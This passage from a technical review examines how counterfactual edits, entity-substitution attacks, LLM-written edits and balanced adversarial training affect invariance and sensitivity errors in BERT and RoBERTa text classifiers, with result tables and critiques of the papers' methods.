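With only two classes, a classifier that gets a review right and its edited version wrong has made an invariance error. The share of pairs with such an error is at most the error rate on the edited reviews, and at least that rate minus the error rate on the originals. For the Bi-LSTM trained on 1,700 original reviews, the share was between 23.6% and 44.3%. Adding the edited reviews to the training data lowered it to at most 8.0%. For BERT, the share fell from between 5.2% and 17.8% to at most 4.9%.

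The fairest baseline for measuring lost accuracy is a classifier trained on 3,400 original reviews, the same amount of data. Against that baseline, BERT lost 1.7 points on the original test set, little more than one standard error with 488 reviews, and a linear classifier lost 1.4 points. The Bi-LSTM and two other classifiers gained between 1.1 and 3.7 points. When the edits were added to 19,000 original reviews, BERT's accuracy on the originals didn't change.

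### Sentence pairs

The second task was natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The pairs came from SNLI, which contains about 570,000. One premise says that an older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. The original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", is a contradiction. One worker changed it to "The man wears glasses", an entailment, and another to "The man wears bifocals", which is neutral because the premise doesn't give the type of glasses.

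Workers edited the hypothesis in some tasks and the premise in others, making one edit for each of the two other labels. Three different workers then checked each label, and the team discarded about 9% of the data. This left 6,664 edited training pairs from about 1,670 originals. Each edit took roughly four minutes and cost $0.65.

| Training pairs for BERT | Original test pairs | Edited premise | Edited hypothesis |
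|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 1,670 original and 6,660 edits | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Performance on the original test pairs fell more here, by 4.3 points. Performance rose 20 points on pairs with an edited premise but only 3.5 points on pairs with an edited hypothesis, where a large amount of ordinary data worked better than the edits.

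The difference between premise and hypothesis comes from a shortcut. Workers who wrote the original SNLI pairs left clues to the label in the hypothesis, so a Bi-LSTM that saw only hypotheses still reached 69.0% on the ordinary test set, about twice the score from always choosing the most common label. On pairs with an edited premise, it scored 15.4%, worse than guessing, because it could not see the edit and the unchanged hypothesis still pointed to the old label. Training on the 8,300 original and edited pairs lowered the hypothesis-only score on the ordinary test set to 44.0%, against 60.2% with the same number of original pairs, because the edits had removed many of these clues.

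All of these gains were measured on test edits made by the same kind of worker under the same instructions as the training edits. BERT could tell original from edited reviews 77.3% of the time, so the edits have a recognizable style. Kaushik and colleagues therefore also tested their review classifiers on other sources. BERT trained on originals and edits scored higher than BERT trained on the same number of original reviews on Amazon product reviews (85.1% against 80.0%), Twitter posts (82.9% against 79.3%) and Yelp reviews (89.4% against 85.3%). These results suggest that the gains for sentiment don't come only from learning the editing style.

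### Questions that the text no longer answers

A program can also make the edits. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) studied excessive invariance, which they call "undersensitivity", in models that answer questions about a passage. Their main data set, SQuAD2.0, includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, for which the correct output is "no answer".

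One attack changes a question so that it should no longer have the same answer. In one example, the passage says that the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. A BERT model asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When the attack replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the probability of "San Mateo" rose to 99%.

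The program works as follows:

1. Find the named entities in the question, such as people, places and dates.
2. Replace one with up to η randomly chosen entities of the same type, drawn from Wikipedia, and run the model on each new question.
3. Stop if any new question makes the old answer more probable than it was for the original question.
4. Otherwise keep the five most promising questions and replace another entity, up to six times.

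A second version replaces ordinary words with others of the same part of speech. It succeeded on up to 95% of questions, but when the researchers inspected 100 of its successes, only 51% were well-formed questions that needed a different answer or had none, compared with 84% for the entity version. With η = 256, the entity version succeeded on 54.7% of the questions the model answered, so about 46% of these questions had an invariance error of the kind the inspection confirmed. This count is conservative because it only includes cases where the probability of the old answer rises, and the model also errs when it keeps that answer with less confidence.

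Welbl and colleagues tried two defences, both of which label altered questions "no answer" and add the loss on them to the ordinary training loss. Data augmentation picks the altered questions at random. Adversarial training runs the attack on the current model and uses the questions that fool it. These questions get a new label, whereas perturbed images keep their original one.

| SQuAD2.0 model | Attack success, η = 32 | Attack success, η = 256 | Exact match, all questions | Exact match, answerable | Exact match, unanswerable |
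|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 44.0% | 54.7% | 73.0% | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| With data augmentation | 4.5% | 18.9% | 73.4% | 66.1% | 80.7% |
| With adversarial training | 11.0% | 28.3% | 73.0% | 69.0% | 77.1% |

Data augmentation cut attack success by about two thirds at the larger search budget without lowering the overall score. It also reduced attack success more than adversarial training did, possibly because adversarial training overfits to the attacks it trains on. On NewsQA, a data set of questions about news articles, attack success fell from 37.3% to 20.8% with augmentation and to 29.1% with adversarial training. Both defences also lowered attack success when the attacks used entities that had not appeared in training. On SQuAD2.0, attack success in this setting was 51.7% for the undefended model, 20.7% with augmentation and 23.8% with adversarial training.

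The overall score stayed stable, but the model shifted towards predicting "no answer". Augmentation lowered exact match on answerable questions by 4.0 points and raised it on unanswerable ones by 4.7. These changes cancel out because about half of the test questions are unanswerable. If nine in ten questions had an answer, the same model would score about three points lower than the undefended one. Some of the drop in attack success may also come from the model predicting "no answer" more often in general, which would help against any altered question, whether or not the model detected the change.

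Other tests suggest that reluctance isn't the whole explanation. In one, the training passages contained a single date, person or number that could be the answer, so a model could learn to pick it without reading the rest of the question. The test passages contained several. Augmentation raised the F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, from 48.0% to 58.9% for questions about numbers, from 58.2% to 65.6% for dates and from 63.1% to 66.6% for people. It also raised F1 from 66.0% to 70.3% on passages with a distracting sentence added. The added sentence doesn't change the right answer, so the higher score indicates fewer sensitivity errors.

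A program set the labels in this experiment. Rauter and colleagues ruined a digit classifier by training it on labels that were also set by an algorithm. The program's labels did no such damage here, probably because replacing a name nearly always changes a question's meaning. Only 5% of the inspected entity attacks still had the original answer.

### No advantage on unfamiliar sentence pairs

The evidence for better generalization is weaker in natural language inference. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on Kaushik and colleagues' 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 original pairs alone. They tested all three models on MNLI, which has the same labels but takes its premises from ten varied sources of text.

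The edited data gave a better median accuracy than the 1,700 originals but no better than the same number of ordinary pairs. This may be because edits repeat most of the original sentence. The set with edits contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one. If so, the money is better spent on new examples, at least for training data meant to generalize to other text.

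The MNLI test doesn't measure invariance errors, because MNLI pairs are not edits of each other. Its result is therefore compatible with the 20-point gain on edited premises that Kaushik and colleagues found. But training on the edits also increased one kind of sensitivity error. When the researchers added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged, RoBERTa did worse after training on the edits than after training on either of the other sets. This is probably because some workers produced contradictions by inserting "not" or "no", which strengthened the link between negation and contradiction already present in SNLI.

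### How one edit can hide another

Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* why flipping the label can teach a model to ignore relevant words. In their example, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something." A worker flips the label to contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The number "two" matches the premise in both versions, so it appears once with each label and doesn't help predict either.

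If a worker edits 100 such pairs, always by changing the verb, then in the resulting 200 pairs a mismatched verb always means contradiction and the number always matches the premise. A model can fit these pairs without comparing numbers. If someone then changes "two" to "three", the model can still output entailment, which is an invariance error. Ordinary data would probably include some contradictions with a mismatched number, from which the model could learn to compare numbers.

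The same process made "horror" irrelevant in the film reviews. The training data can't show whether workers left a word alone because it doesn't matter or because they flipped the label another way.

Joshi and He prove a version of this for linear regression. The label y is +1 or −1. Two sets of features, r1 and r2, are truly related to the label, while a spurious set s has a link with the label that disappears at test time. Each feature is y times a fixed mean plus random noise. The edit reverses r1 and the label but leaves r2 and s unchanged. The product of y and r2 therefore averages to r2's fixed mean over the original examples and to minus that mean over the edited copies. These cancel, as they do for s, so the regression gives both r2 and s a weight of zero.

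Dropping s helps and dropping r2 hurts. Let a be the share of the true signal (the squared length of its mean) that lies in r1. Joshi and He measure the average squared difference between a model's output and that of an ideal model that uses r1 and r2 and ignores s. With noise of variance 1 and means of length 1 for both the true and the spurious features, the error without edits works out to 1/6, and with incomplete edits to

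(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

The second error is 0.30 when the edits cover a quarter of the signal, nearly twice as large as without edits, and 0.07 when they cover three quarters. The paper gives 0.767 as the share below which edits do harm, but under its stated assumptions the threshold appears to be 0.5. Either way, edits that cover too little of what determines the label can be worse than none.

To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits of Kaushik and colleagues by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table shows accuracy on test edits of each type.

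| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace a word | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Edits that replace a phrase | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

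Training on word replacements or insertions improved accuracy on the same type of edit by about four points and lowered it on every other type in the table. When a number changed, training on any of the three edited sets gave lower accuracy than training on ordinary pairs, as expected from the example with the children. Accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of up to five points, which could explain some of the smaller differences but not the losses after training on insertions.

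Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, were more favourable. Training with word replacements beat ordinary training on every type of edit, by 1.7 to 11.8 points, although training with negation edits was slightly worse on two types. The edits made up only 683 of the 9,427 training examples, so the ordinary examples could still teach the model about features that the edits left unchanged. That may account for part of the difference, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

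With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. But collecting more edits under the same instructions didn't keep helping, and edited SNLI data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. The edits raised MNLI accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% with BERT but lowered it from 73.8% to 70.0% with RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text. The negation problem also recurred, with accuracy on hypotheses containing the added phrase "and false is not true" falling from 57.5% to 49.6%.

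### Edits written by language models

Joshi and He suggested having a generative model write more varied edits and asking people to label them. Later work has mostly tried to avoid human labeling. In *Truth or Twist?* (2025), Wang, Nguyen and colleagues checked how often such edits really change the label. Five language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each edited texts from three data sets using two prompting methods. Ninety native English speakers chose the best label for a sample of 45 edits per setting.

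| Task | True label flipped, lowest to highest of ten settings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| News topic (four classes) | 62% to 87% | 75% |
| Film-review sentences (two classes) | 42% to 73% | 58% |
| Natural language inference (three classes) | 100% in every setting | 100% |

With 45 edits, each figure has a standard error of up to about seven percentage points. On film-review sentences, about four edits in ten kept their original label, so treating every edit as successful would train the classifier on a wrong label in those cases. The perfect score on inference means only that people chose a label other than the original one, and with three classes this may not be the intended label.

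Using another model to check the labels doesn't yet solve the problem. The flip rates estimated by the best of the 15 judge models in the study differed from people's by 22.78 points on average. On film-review sentences, a BERT classifier's estimates were 17 to 37 points higher than people's in nine of the ten settings. On inference, all the judges' estimates were too low. (The paper describes its subtraction the other way round, which would put some judges' rates above 100% and others below zero.) Wang and colleagues report that training on labels from judges that agreed better with people gave better accuracy and robustness, and they conclude that a fully automatic pipeline is inadequate.

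*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) improves the edits by repetition. A language model edits a text, and if a classifier doesn't then predict the target label, the language model gets feedback and tries again. When the language model wrote feedback on its own edits, BERT's prediction changed on 98% to almost 100% of film reviews, compared with 59% to 92% for FIZLE, which tries only once. On news topics, the rates were 73% to 90% for iFlip and 16% to 42% for FIZLE.

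These rates measure changes in BERT's predictions, and nobody checked the true labels. Like Bender and colleagues' image generator, the loop looks for edits that change the classifier's prediction, so it passes over those that would expose an invariance error. Even so, the team reports that training on the edits improved accuracy on both the original test sets and test edits that people had labelled. The second result is the relevant one here because those test edits were not selected for their effect on the classifier's predictions.

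Results also vary by task and language. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) compares classifiers trained with and without edits by language models, and tests them on edits labelled by people. On SIB200, a topic classification task, training on the edits generally improved accuracy in all languages tested. On XNLI, a multilingual natural language inference task, it consistently reduced accuracy in English, while training on edits in several languages noticeably improved accuracy in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. The English result is worse than that of Kaushik and colleagues, who found that training on human edits raised accuracy on edited pairs. Wrong labels could explain the difference, as could the model edits being less varied than those written by several hundred workers.

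## Balanced adversarial training for language classifiers

People wrote most of the edits in the previous section, and the classifier learned each edited text with its new label. An antonym dictionary is a cheaper source of edits. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) replaces single words with their opposites and trains a classifier to represent the altered sentence differently from the original, without giving the altered sentence a new label. The paper tests the method on the same small models, BERT and RoBERTa.

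### Fickle and obstinate examples

Chen and colleagues call an input that causes a sensitivity error a "fickle example", because the model changes its answer too easily. They call an input that causes an invariance error an "obstinate example".

In one example, BERT classified the Quora questions "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" as duplicates with 92.2% probability. Changing "digital" to "digitized" in the first question made BERT output "not duplicate" with 92.3% probability, although the meaning had hardly changed. Changing "difference" to "sameness" reversed the question's meaning, but BERT still output "duplicate", with 97.6% probability.

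The synonym attack searches for fickle examples and succeeds if the prediction changes. It starts with the words that matter most to the prediction, and it can replace any number of words with near neighbours in a set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. Each replacement must be the same part of speech and, according to another model, keep the sentence's meaning similar. The antonym attack searches for obstinate examples and succeeds if the prediction stays the same. It also starts with the most important words, but it replaces only one word, with an antonym from WordNet, a lexical database.

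The main data sets were MNLI and Quora Question Pairs (QQP), in which the classifier decides whether two questions are duplicates. The antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite, which is likely to change the relation between two sentences. For this attack, the researchers left out neutral MNLI pairs, which might stay neutral, and non-duplicate question pairs, which an antonym is unlikely to turn into duplicates.

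### Synonym training and antonym errors

The researchers first tested whether training against synonym swaps causes more antonym errors. They used a method from *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), which randomly replaces words with near-synonyms in every training step and keeps the original label.

SAFER can also guarantee that no synonym attack will change its answer on a given sentence. It classifies a sentence by generating many random variants and outputting the class that the classifier chooses most often. Suppose a sentence has two words with synonyms, and replacing either with a synonym leaves at least 90% of that word's possible random substitutes the same. A synonym attack can then shift a class's share of the votes by at most 1 − 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.19, so the answer is certified if the leading class is more than 0.38 ahead of the next one. On film reviews, an ordinary BERT classifier scored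 91% on clean text and 20.1% under a synonym attack, while SAFER certified correct answers on 87.35% of reviews. The certificate assumes that synonyms never change the true label, much as the robustness proofs for MNIST assume that small pixel changes never do.

Chen and colleagues trained with random synonym swaps for 15 epochs and do not mention the vote among variants. On MNLI, the synonym attack's success rate against BERT fell from about 36% to 11%, while the antonym attack's rose from about 56% (57.48% in their results table) to 63%. For RoBERTa, the synonym attack's success rate fell from 31% to 10%, and the antonym attack's rose from 56% to 67%.

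Synonym training should enforce a wrong label less often than adversarial training on images does. Ye and colleagues adjusted their word vectors to keep antonyms far apart. Some swaps still change the meaning, as in Chen and colleagues' example of "the whole race of human kind" becoming "the whole competition of human kind". But the rise in antonym errors may also come from classifiers learning more generally that changing a few words rarely affects the answer. Small perturbation limits had a similar side effect on MNIST.

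Smaller training batches strengthened both effects, giving fewer synonym errors and more antonym errors. The paper suggests that small batches make the model overfit to synonym swaps. Smaller batches also mean more updates per epoch, so the stronger effects may simply come from more training on the same objective.

When the attack added or removed a negation, for example by changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it", SAFER training made it more successful on QQP but had no significant effect on MNLI. The side effect therefore depends on the kind of edit and on the task.

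Chen and colleagues describe their study as the first on this tradeoff in language processing, but *CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar result a year earlier. The study used FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that perturbs a model's word vectors instead of the words. On film reviews, FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy from 88.7% to 91.9% when a synonym attack had altered the text, but lowered it from 89.8% to 87.7% when people had edited the text to reverse the verdict. On the sentence pairs of SNLI, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.1% under synonym attack and fell from 73.0% to 71.4% on label-changing edits. RoBERTa lost only 0.4 and 0.6 points on the label-changing edits, which could be chance. Still, these tests are more direct evidence of the tradeoff than the antonym attack, because people set the new labels.

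### Pulling synonyms closer and pushing antonyms away

Chen and colleagues attribute the tradeoff to what Tramèr and colleagues call distance-oracle misalignment. This is the problem described earlier for pixel distances, where an edit that changes the true label can change the input less than an edit that keeps the label.

The CLINE study measured something similar in the internal representations of language models. Wang and colleagues took 9,626 sentences from film reviews and made two copies of each, one with a word replaced by a synonym and one with a word replaced by an antonym. They then tested which copy's representation was more similar to the original's. With a similarity score that compares sentences word by word, the synonym copy was closer in fewer than half of cases even at the best layer, 47.0% for BERT and 45.1% for RoBERTa.

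Balanced training tries to correct these distances through contrastive learning, which brings the representations of chosen pairs of inputs together and pushes those of other pairs apart. For each sentence x, the program makes a version x_f with synonyms and a version x_o with an antonym. As in SAFER, it picks the words at random and does not check whether the versions fool the model. Let d be the distance between two representations, from 0 for the same direction to 1. The pairwise version of the loss is

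−log f(y | x) + α · d(x, x_f) + β · max(0, m − d(x, x_o)),

where f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of the original sentence. The α term pulls the synonym version towards the original. The β term pushes the antonym version away until it is at least a margin m from the original.

The triplet version compares the two distances with each other:

−log f(y | x) + λ · max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o)).

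Suppose the synonym version is at a distance of 0.3 and the antonym version at 0.2. With a margin of 1, the triplet term is 0.3 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.1. If training moves the synonym version to 0.1 and the antonym version to 0.8, the term falls to 0.1 + 1 − 0.8 = 0.3.

The first term in the printed formulas lacks its minus sign, so minimizing it would train the model to misclassify. The paper also gives cosine similarity as the distance, but cosine similarity is largest for sentences with the same representation. The distance must be 1 minus the cosine similarity for the loss to work as the text describes.

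Chen and colleagues got the best results with a margin of 1. If distances never exceed 1, neither maximum cuts off at zero at this margin, so the triplet loss is always λ · (d(x, x_f) + 1 − d(x, x_o)), and the pairwise loss with α = β = λ is the same expression. Any difference between the two losses' results must then come from the weights or from chance. Cosine similarity can be negative, though, which would allow distances above 1. In that case the pairwise loss stops pushing the antonym version away at a distance of 1, while the triplet loss continues until the antonym version is 1 further away than the synonym version.

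Neither version uses a label for x_o, so wrong labels can't cause the harm they did in the digit experiments of Rauter and colleagues. But the loss doesn't indicate which new answer is right, so the classifier has to learn that from the ordinary training examples.

### Results on sentence pairs

The comparison includes a second defence against synonym attacks, A2T ("attacking to training"), from Yoo and Qi's *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021). It is similar to adversarial training for images. Before each epoch, it attacks the current model on about 20% of the training texts, replacing important words with synonyms until the prediction changes. The model then trains on the original and altered texts with equal weight, keeping the original labels. A2T finds the important words from the gradient of the loss, which takes a single pass through the model, while TextFooler,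 an older attack, deletes each word in turn to see how the prediction changes. Attacking 1,000 film reviews took A2T 5,988 seconds and TextFooler 17,268.

The table gives Chen and colleagues' results. "Antonym" and "synonym" are attack success rates, so lower is better. Most figures are averages over three training runs, but those for A2T appear to come from a single run.

| Model and training | MNLI accuracy | MNLI antonym | MNLI synonym | QQP accuracy | QQP antonym | QQP synonym |
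|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.01% | 57.48% | 36.63% | 90.78% | 44.94% | 21.16% |
| BERT, A2T | 84.44% | 56.51% | 21.67% | 90.70% | 36.27% | 14.71% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.81% | 63.33% | 10.61% | 90.85% | 50.10% | 4.83% |
| BERT, balanced (pairwise) | 84.03% | 35.47% | 26.70% | 90.31% | 22.46% | 16.00% |
| BERT, balanced (triplet) | 84.66% | 34.25% | 25.70% | 90.82% | 16.24% | 15.73% |
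| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.74% | 55.86% | 30.86% | 91.18% | 40.52% | 18.90% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 86.98% | 56.84% | 19.78% | 91.14% | 42.42% | 13.04% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.18% | 67.15% | 10.00% | 91.26% | 46.07% | 4.87% |
| RoBERTa, balanced (pairwise) | 87.23% | 38.68% | 27.29% | 90.19% | 15.29% | 16.58% |
| RoBERTa, balanced (triplet) | 87.44% | 33.02% | 27.54% | 91.04% | 13.02% | 16.89% |

For BERT on MNLI, the triplet version lowered the success rate of antonym attacks by 23 points and that of synonym attacks by 11 points compared with ordinary training. Antonym attack success fell as much for RoBERTa, and it fell more on QQP, by about two thirds. Synonym attack success fell less for RoBERTa, by 3.3 points on MNLI and 2.0 on QQP. Accuracy on unmodified pairs rose slightly for BERT on MNLI, from 84.01% to 84.66%, and never fell by more than a point elsewhere.

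Balanced training protects much less against synonym attacks than SAFER does. On MNLI, synonym attacks on BERT succeeded 10.61% of the time with SAFER and 25.70% with the triplet version of balanced training. On QQP, they were more than three times as likely to succeed with the triplet version as with SAFER. Synonym attacks also succeeded less often with A2T than with balanced training in all four comparisons.

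The A2T results complicate the claim that training against synonyms increases invariance errors. Compared with ordinary training, A2T changed the success rate of antonym attacks by at most one point for both models on MNLI, lowered it by 8.7 points for BERT on QQP, and raised it by 1.9 points for RoBERTa on QQP. Only SAFER raised it in every case. Perhaps invariance errors increase only when training makes a model very insensitive to synonyms, or only when it perturbs every training sentence.

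As with the digit networks, which method is better overall depends on the mix of attacks. If a share p of the attacks on BERT's MNLI answers are antonym attacks and the rest are synonym attacks, the average success rate in percent is 10.61 + 52.72p against SAFER and 25.70 + 8.55p against the triplet version of balanced training. These rates are equal at p = 0.34, so balanced training is better if more than about a third of the attacks use antonyms. On QQP, the threshold is about a quarter. Against an attacker who always picks the more successful attack, balanced training beats SAFER on both data sets. For BERT on MNLI, such an attacker succeeds 34.25% of the time against balanced training and 63.33% of the time against SAFER.

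The comparison with SAFER is not quite even, because SAFER's figures match those the researchers report after 15 epochs of training, while the balanced models trained for two or three. SAFER's synonym errors fell and its antonym errors rose as training continued, so stopping it after three epochs would probably have narrowed both gaps.

BERT showed the same pattern on two smaller tests. On SNLI, the success rate of antonym attacks fell from 69.90% with ordinary training to 44.19% with the triplet version, and the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 27.46% to 15.49%. SAFER lowered the synonym rate further, to 4.21%. On MRPC, a set of possible paraphrases, the antonym rate fell from 67.79% to 45.22% and the synonym rate from 8.23% to 6.62%. Accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points on both tests.

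### Loss weights and tuning

The tradeoff appears when the method's loss weights change. With the pairwise loss on MNLI, a larger α, which pulls synonym versions closer, raised the success rate of antonym attacks, while a larger β, which pushes antonym versions away, slightly raised that of synonym attacks. The best setting for BERT was α = 1.0 and β = 1.2. With the triplet loss, a larger λ lowered accuracy on unmodified pairs. Margins closer to 1 lowered the success of both attacks, especially for the triplet version. Batch size, which had mattered for SAFER, made little difference. With batches of 8, 16 and 32 examples, the success rate stayed between 25.7% and 25.9% for synonym attacks and between 31.1% and 34.6% for antonym attacks.

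The reported scores come from validation data, and the researchers appear to have chosen the weights and the margin on the MNLI validation set, which tends to inflate the balanced models' results. A second MNLI validation set, drawn from sources absent from the training data, offers a partial check. On it, the triplet version lowered the success rate of antonym attacks on BERT from 58.59% to 34.55% and of synonym attacks from 41.15% to 29.02%, about the same improvements as before.

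### What a failed antonym attack shows

An antonym attack fails whenever the model changes its answer, even if the new answer is wrong. In one MNLI example, the premise is that employers are still driving, and the attack changes "employers" to "employee" in the hypothesis. The premise doesn't mention employees, so the right answer should change from entailment to neutral. If a model answered "contradiction", the attack would still count as failed. The MNLI success rates therefore give at best a lower bound on the share of errors, and the table does not show how much of the 23-point gain consists of correct answers. QQP has only two answers, so a changed answer there is right whenever the true label has changed.

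It is also uncertain how often antonym substitution changes the true label. Chen and colleagues write that antonyms change the meaning most of the time, but they report no human check of the edited pairs. They give a counterexample in which the premise begins "the weather is great" and goes on to suggest going out to have fun. Changing "great" to "bad" does not affect whether the premise implies that people should have some outdoor activities. The attack therefore counts as a success even though the model is right to keep its answer.

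The loss in balanced adversarial training pushes the antonym version away even when the true label stays the same. Suppose one in five attacked pairs keeps its true label. A perfect classifier would keep its answer on those pairs, so the antonym success rate against it would be 20%. A rate of 13%, like RoBERTa's on QQP, would then mean that the model wrongly changed its answer on some of those pairs. The synonym attack would miss these new sensitivity errors because it never uses antonyms. The true share of pairs that keep their label is unknown, but it could be large. In the word-replacing attack of Welbl and colleagues, only about half of the successes held up when the researchers inspected them.

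The balanced models are trained and tested on the same kind of edit, which replaces one word at a time with an antonym from WordNet. A model could learn that certain pairs of words, such as "difference" and "sameness", require a different answer, and still miss a changed number or a rearranged sentence. Joshi and He found this kind of gap with human edits. Chen and colleagues tested negation only on models trained with SAFER and leave other kinds of attack to future work.

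They also plot the models' representations as evidence that balanced training repairs the misaligned distances. The plot uses t-SNE to show 500 MNLI examples, with their synonym and antonym versions, in two dimensions. With ordinary training and SAFER, all three versions of a sentence lie close together, while with balanced training the antonym versions lie further away. But t-SNE mainly preserves which points are close neighbours, so the distances between separate groups mean little. The loss also directly rewards this separation for edits of the same kind, so the plot mostly confirms that training worked as intended. Measured distances on edits by human writers would be better evidence that the representation reflects meaning.

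### Antonyms before fine-tuning

CLINE, the 2021 method behind the measurements above, also uses dictionary antonyms, but its test edits came from people. Wang and colleagues continued RoBERTa's pretraining on books and Wikipedia, before it had learned any classification task. For each text, a program made a copy with about 40% of the words replaced by synonyms or related forms, and another with about 20% replaced by antonyms or random words. One part of the loss,

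−log [ s(x, x_syn) / (s(x, x_syn) + s(x, x_ant)) ],

is small when the similarity s between the text and its synonym copy is much larger than the similarity between the text and its antonym copy. Other parts train the model to fill in hidden words and to detect which words the program replaced. The researchers then trained the model on each task in the usual way.

The researchers tested balanced adversarial training on sets of examples that people had edited to change the label. "Both right" is the share of cases in which the model classified both the original and its edited version correctly.

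| Test | RoBERTa, edited | CLINE, edited | RoBERTa, both right | CLINE, both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.0% | 93.9% | 87.1% | 88.5% |
| For or against a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 78.8% | 80.2% | 65.0% | 72.2% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 60.6% | 63.9% | 43.9% | 47.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.2% | 76.0% | 67.8% | 69.2% |

Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on average on edited examples and by about 1.7 points on the originals, so much of the gain on edited examples may reflect a generally better model. If the accuracy on originals covers the same examples, subtracting the "both right" figure from it gives the share of cases in which the model got the original right but an edited version wrong. That share fell from 15.6% to 9.4% on PERSPECTRUM but changed by less than a point on the other three tests, rising slightly on BoolQ. The researchers chose each model's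 learning rate by its score on the edited test examples, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

The antonym copies contributed. When the researchers replaced them with randomly chosen sentences, the "both right" figure fell from 72.2% to 65.9% on PERSPECTRUM and from 47.8% to 44.5% on BoolQ, almost back to RoBERTa's level. CLINE also raised average accuracy on synonym-altered examples by about half a point. Adding FreeLB raised it further, but Wang and colleagues do not report how the combination did on label-changing edits, where FreeLB had made ordinary models worse.

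The gains are much smaller than the 20 to 30 points that balanced training achieved against its own antonym attack. The methods differ in many ways and the measures are not comparable, but CLINE's results suggest that models trained with dictionary antonyms may improve much less on edits that people write.

### Label-changed digits in the positive role

The small MNIST experiment by Ovalle and colleagues, mentioned earlier, also uses triplet losses. A triplet loss pulls a positive example towards an anchor and pushes a negative example away from it. In balanced training, the anchor is the original sentence, the positive is the synonym version and the negative is the antonym version.

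Their loss extends one from *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019), which found that an attack moves an image's representation away from its true class and towards the wrong one. The researchers therefore used the attacked image as the anchor, an unmodified image of the same true class as the positive, and the closest image of another class in the training batch as the negative. Compared with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under a strong PGD attack from 45.21% to 50.03% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.14% to 86.21%. Both the attack and the defence assume that the small perturbation leaves the true class unchanged.

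Ovalle and colleagues use two triplet terms, both with an unmodified digit as the anchor and a digit of another class as the negative. In the sensitivity term, the positive is the anchor with a small adversarial perturbation. In the invariance term, the positive is the anchor edited by Tramèr and colleagues' program, which tries to turn the digit into a different one. The table gives accuracy on MNIST, averaged over three training runs.

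| Training | Unmodified digits | Small perturbations | Label-changing edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.02% | 98.95% | 85.67% |
| With the sensitivity term | 99.38% | 99.17% | 82.49% |
| With both terms | 99.09% | 98.98% | 87.80% |

Balanced training pushes label-changed inputs away from the original, whereas the invariance term pulls them towards it. If the program turns a "3" into a "5", the loss pulls the edited "5" towards the original "3" and pushes the "3" away from digits of other classes, possibly including real fives. This trains the network to treat the edited "5" as a "3", which is an invariance error.

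The claimed improvement depends on which label counted as correct for the edited digits, which Ovalle and colleagues do not specify. They edited each MNIST image once and do not mention human labellers, so they presumably used the original label, or perhaps the program's target digit. If they used the target digit, a score of 85.67% would mean that the adversarially trained network recognized the new digit far more often than people do, since the program's edits convinced people at most 55% of the time.

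The original label is therefore more likely. In that case, 87.80% is the share of edited digits on which the network kept its old answer, which is an error for every digit that really changed. The results also fit what the loss rewards, since adding the invariance term raised this share from 82.49% to 87.80%. Some of these answers would be right, because many edits fail to change the digit. The provably robust network described earlier also matched the original labels of such edits far more often than the human labels. Without human labels, the 5.3-point rise can't be counted as a defence against invariance errors, and it may mean that the network makes more of them.

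A direct fix based on balanced training could use the edited "5" as the negative and a slightly perturbed "3" as the positive. But where the program's edits failed, training would push digits that are still threes away from other threes. People would have to sort the edits first, as they did for the simultaneous training of Rauter and colleagues.

### Larger language models

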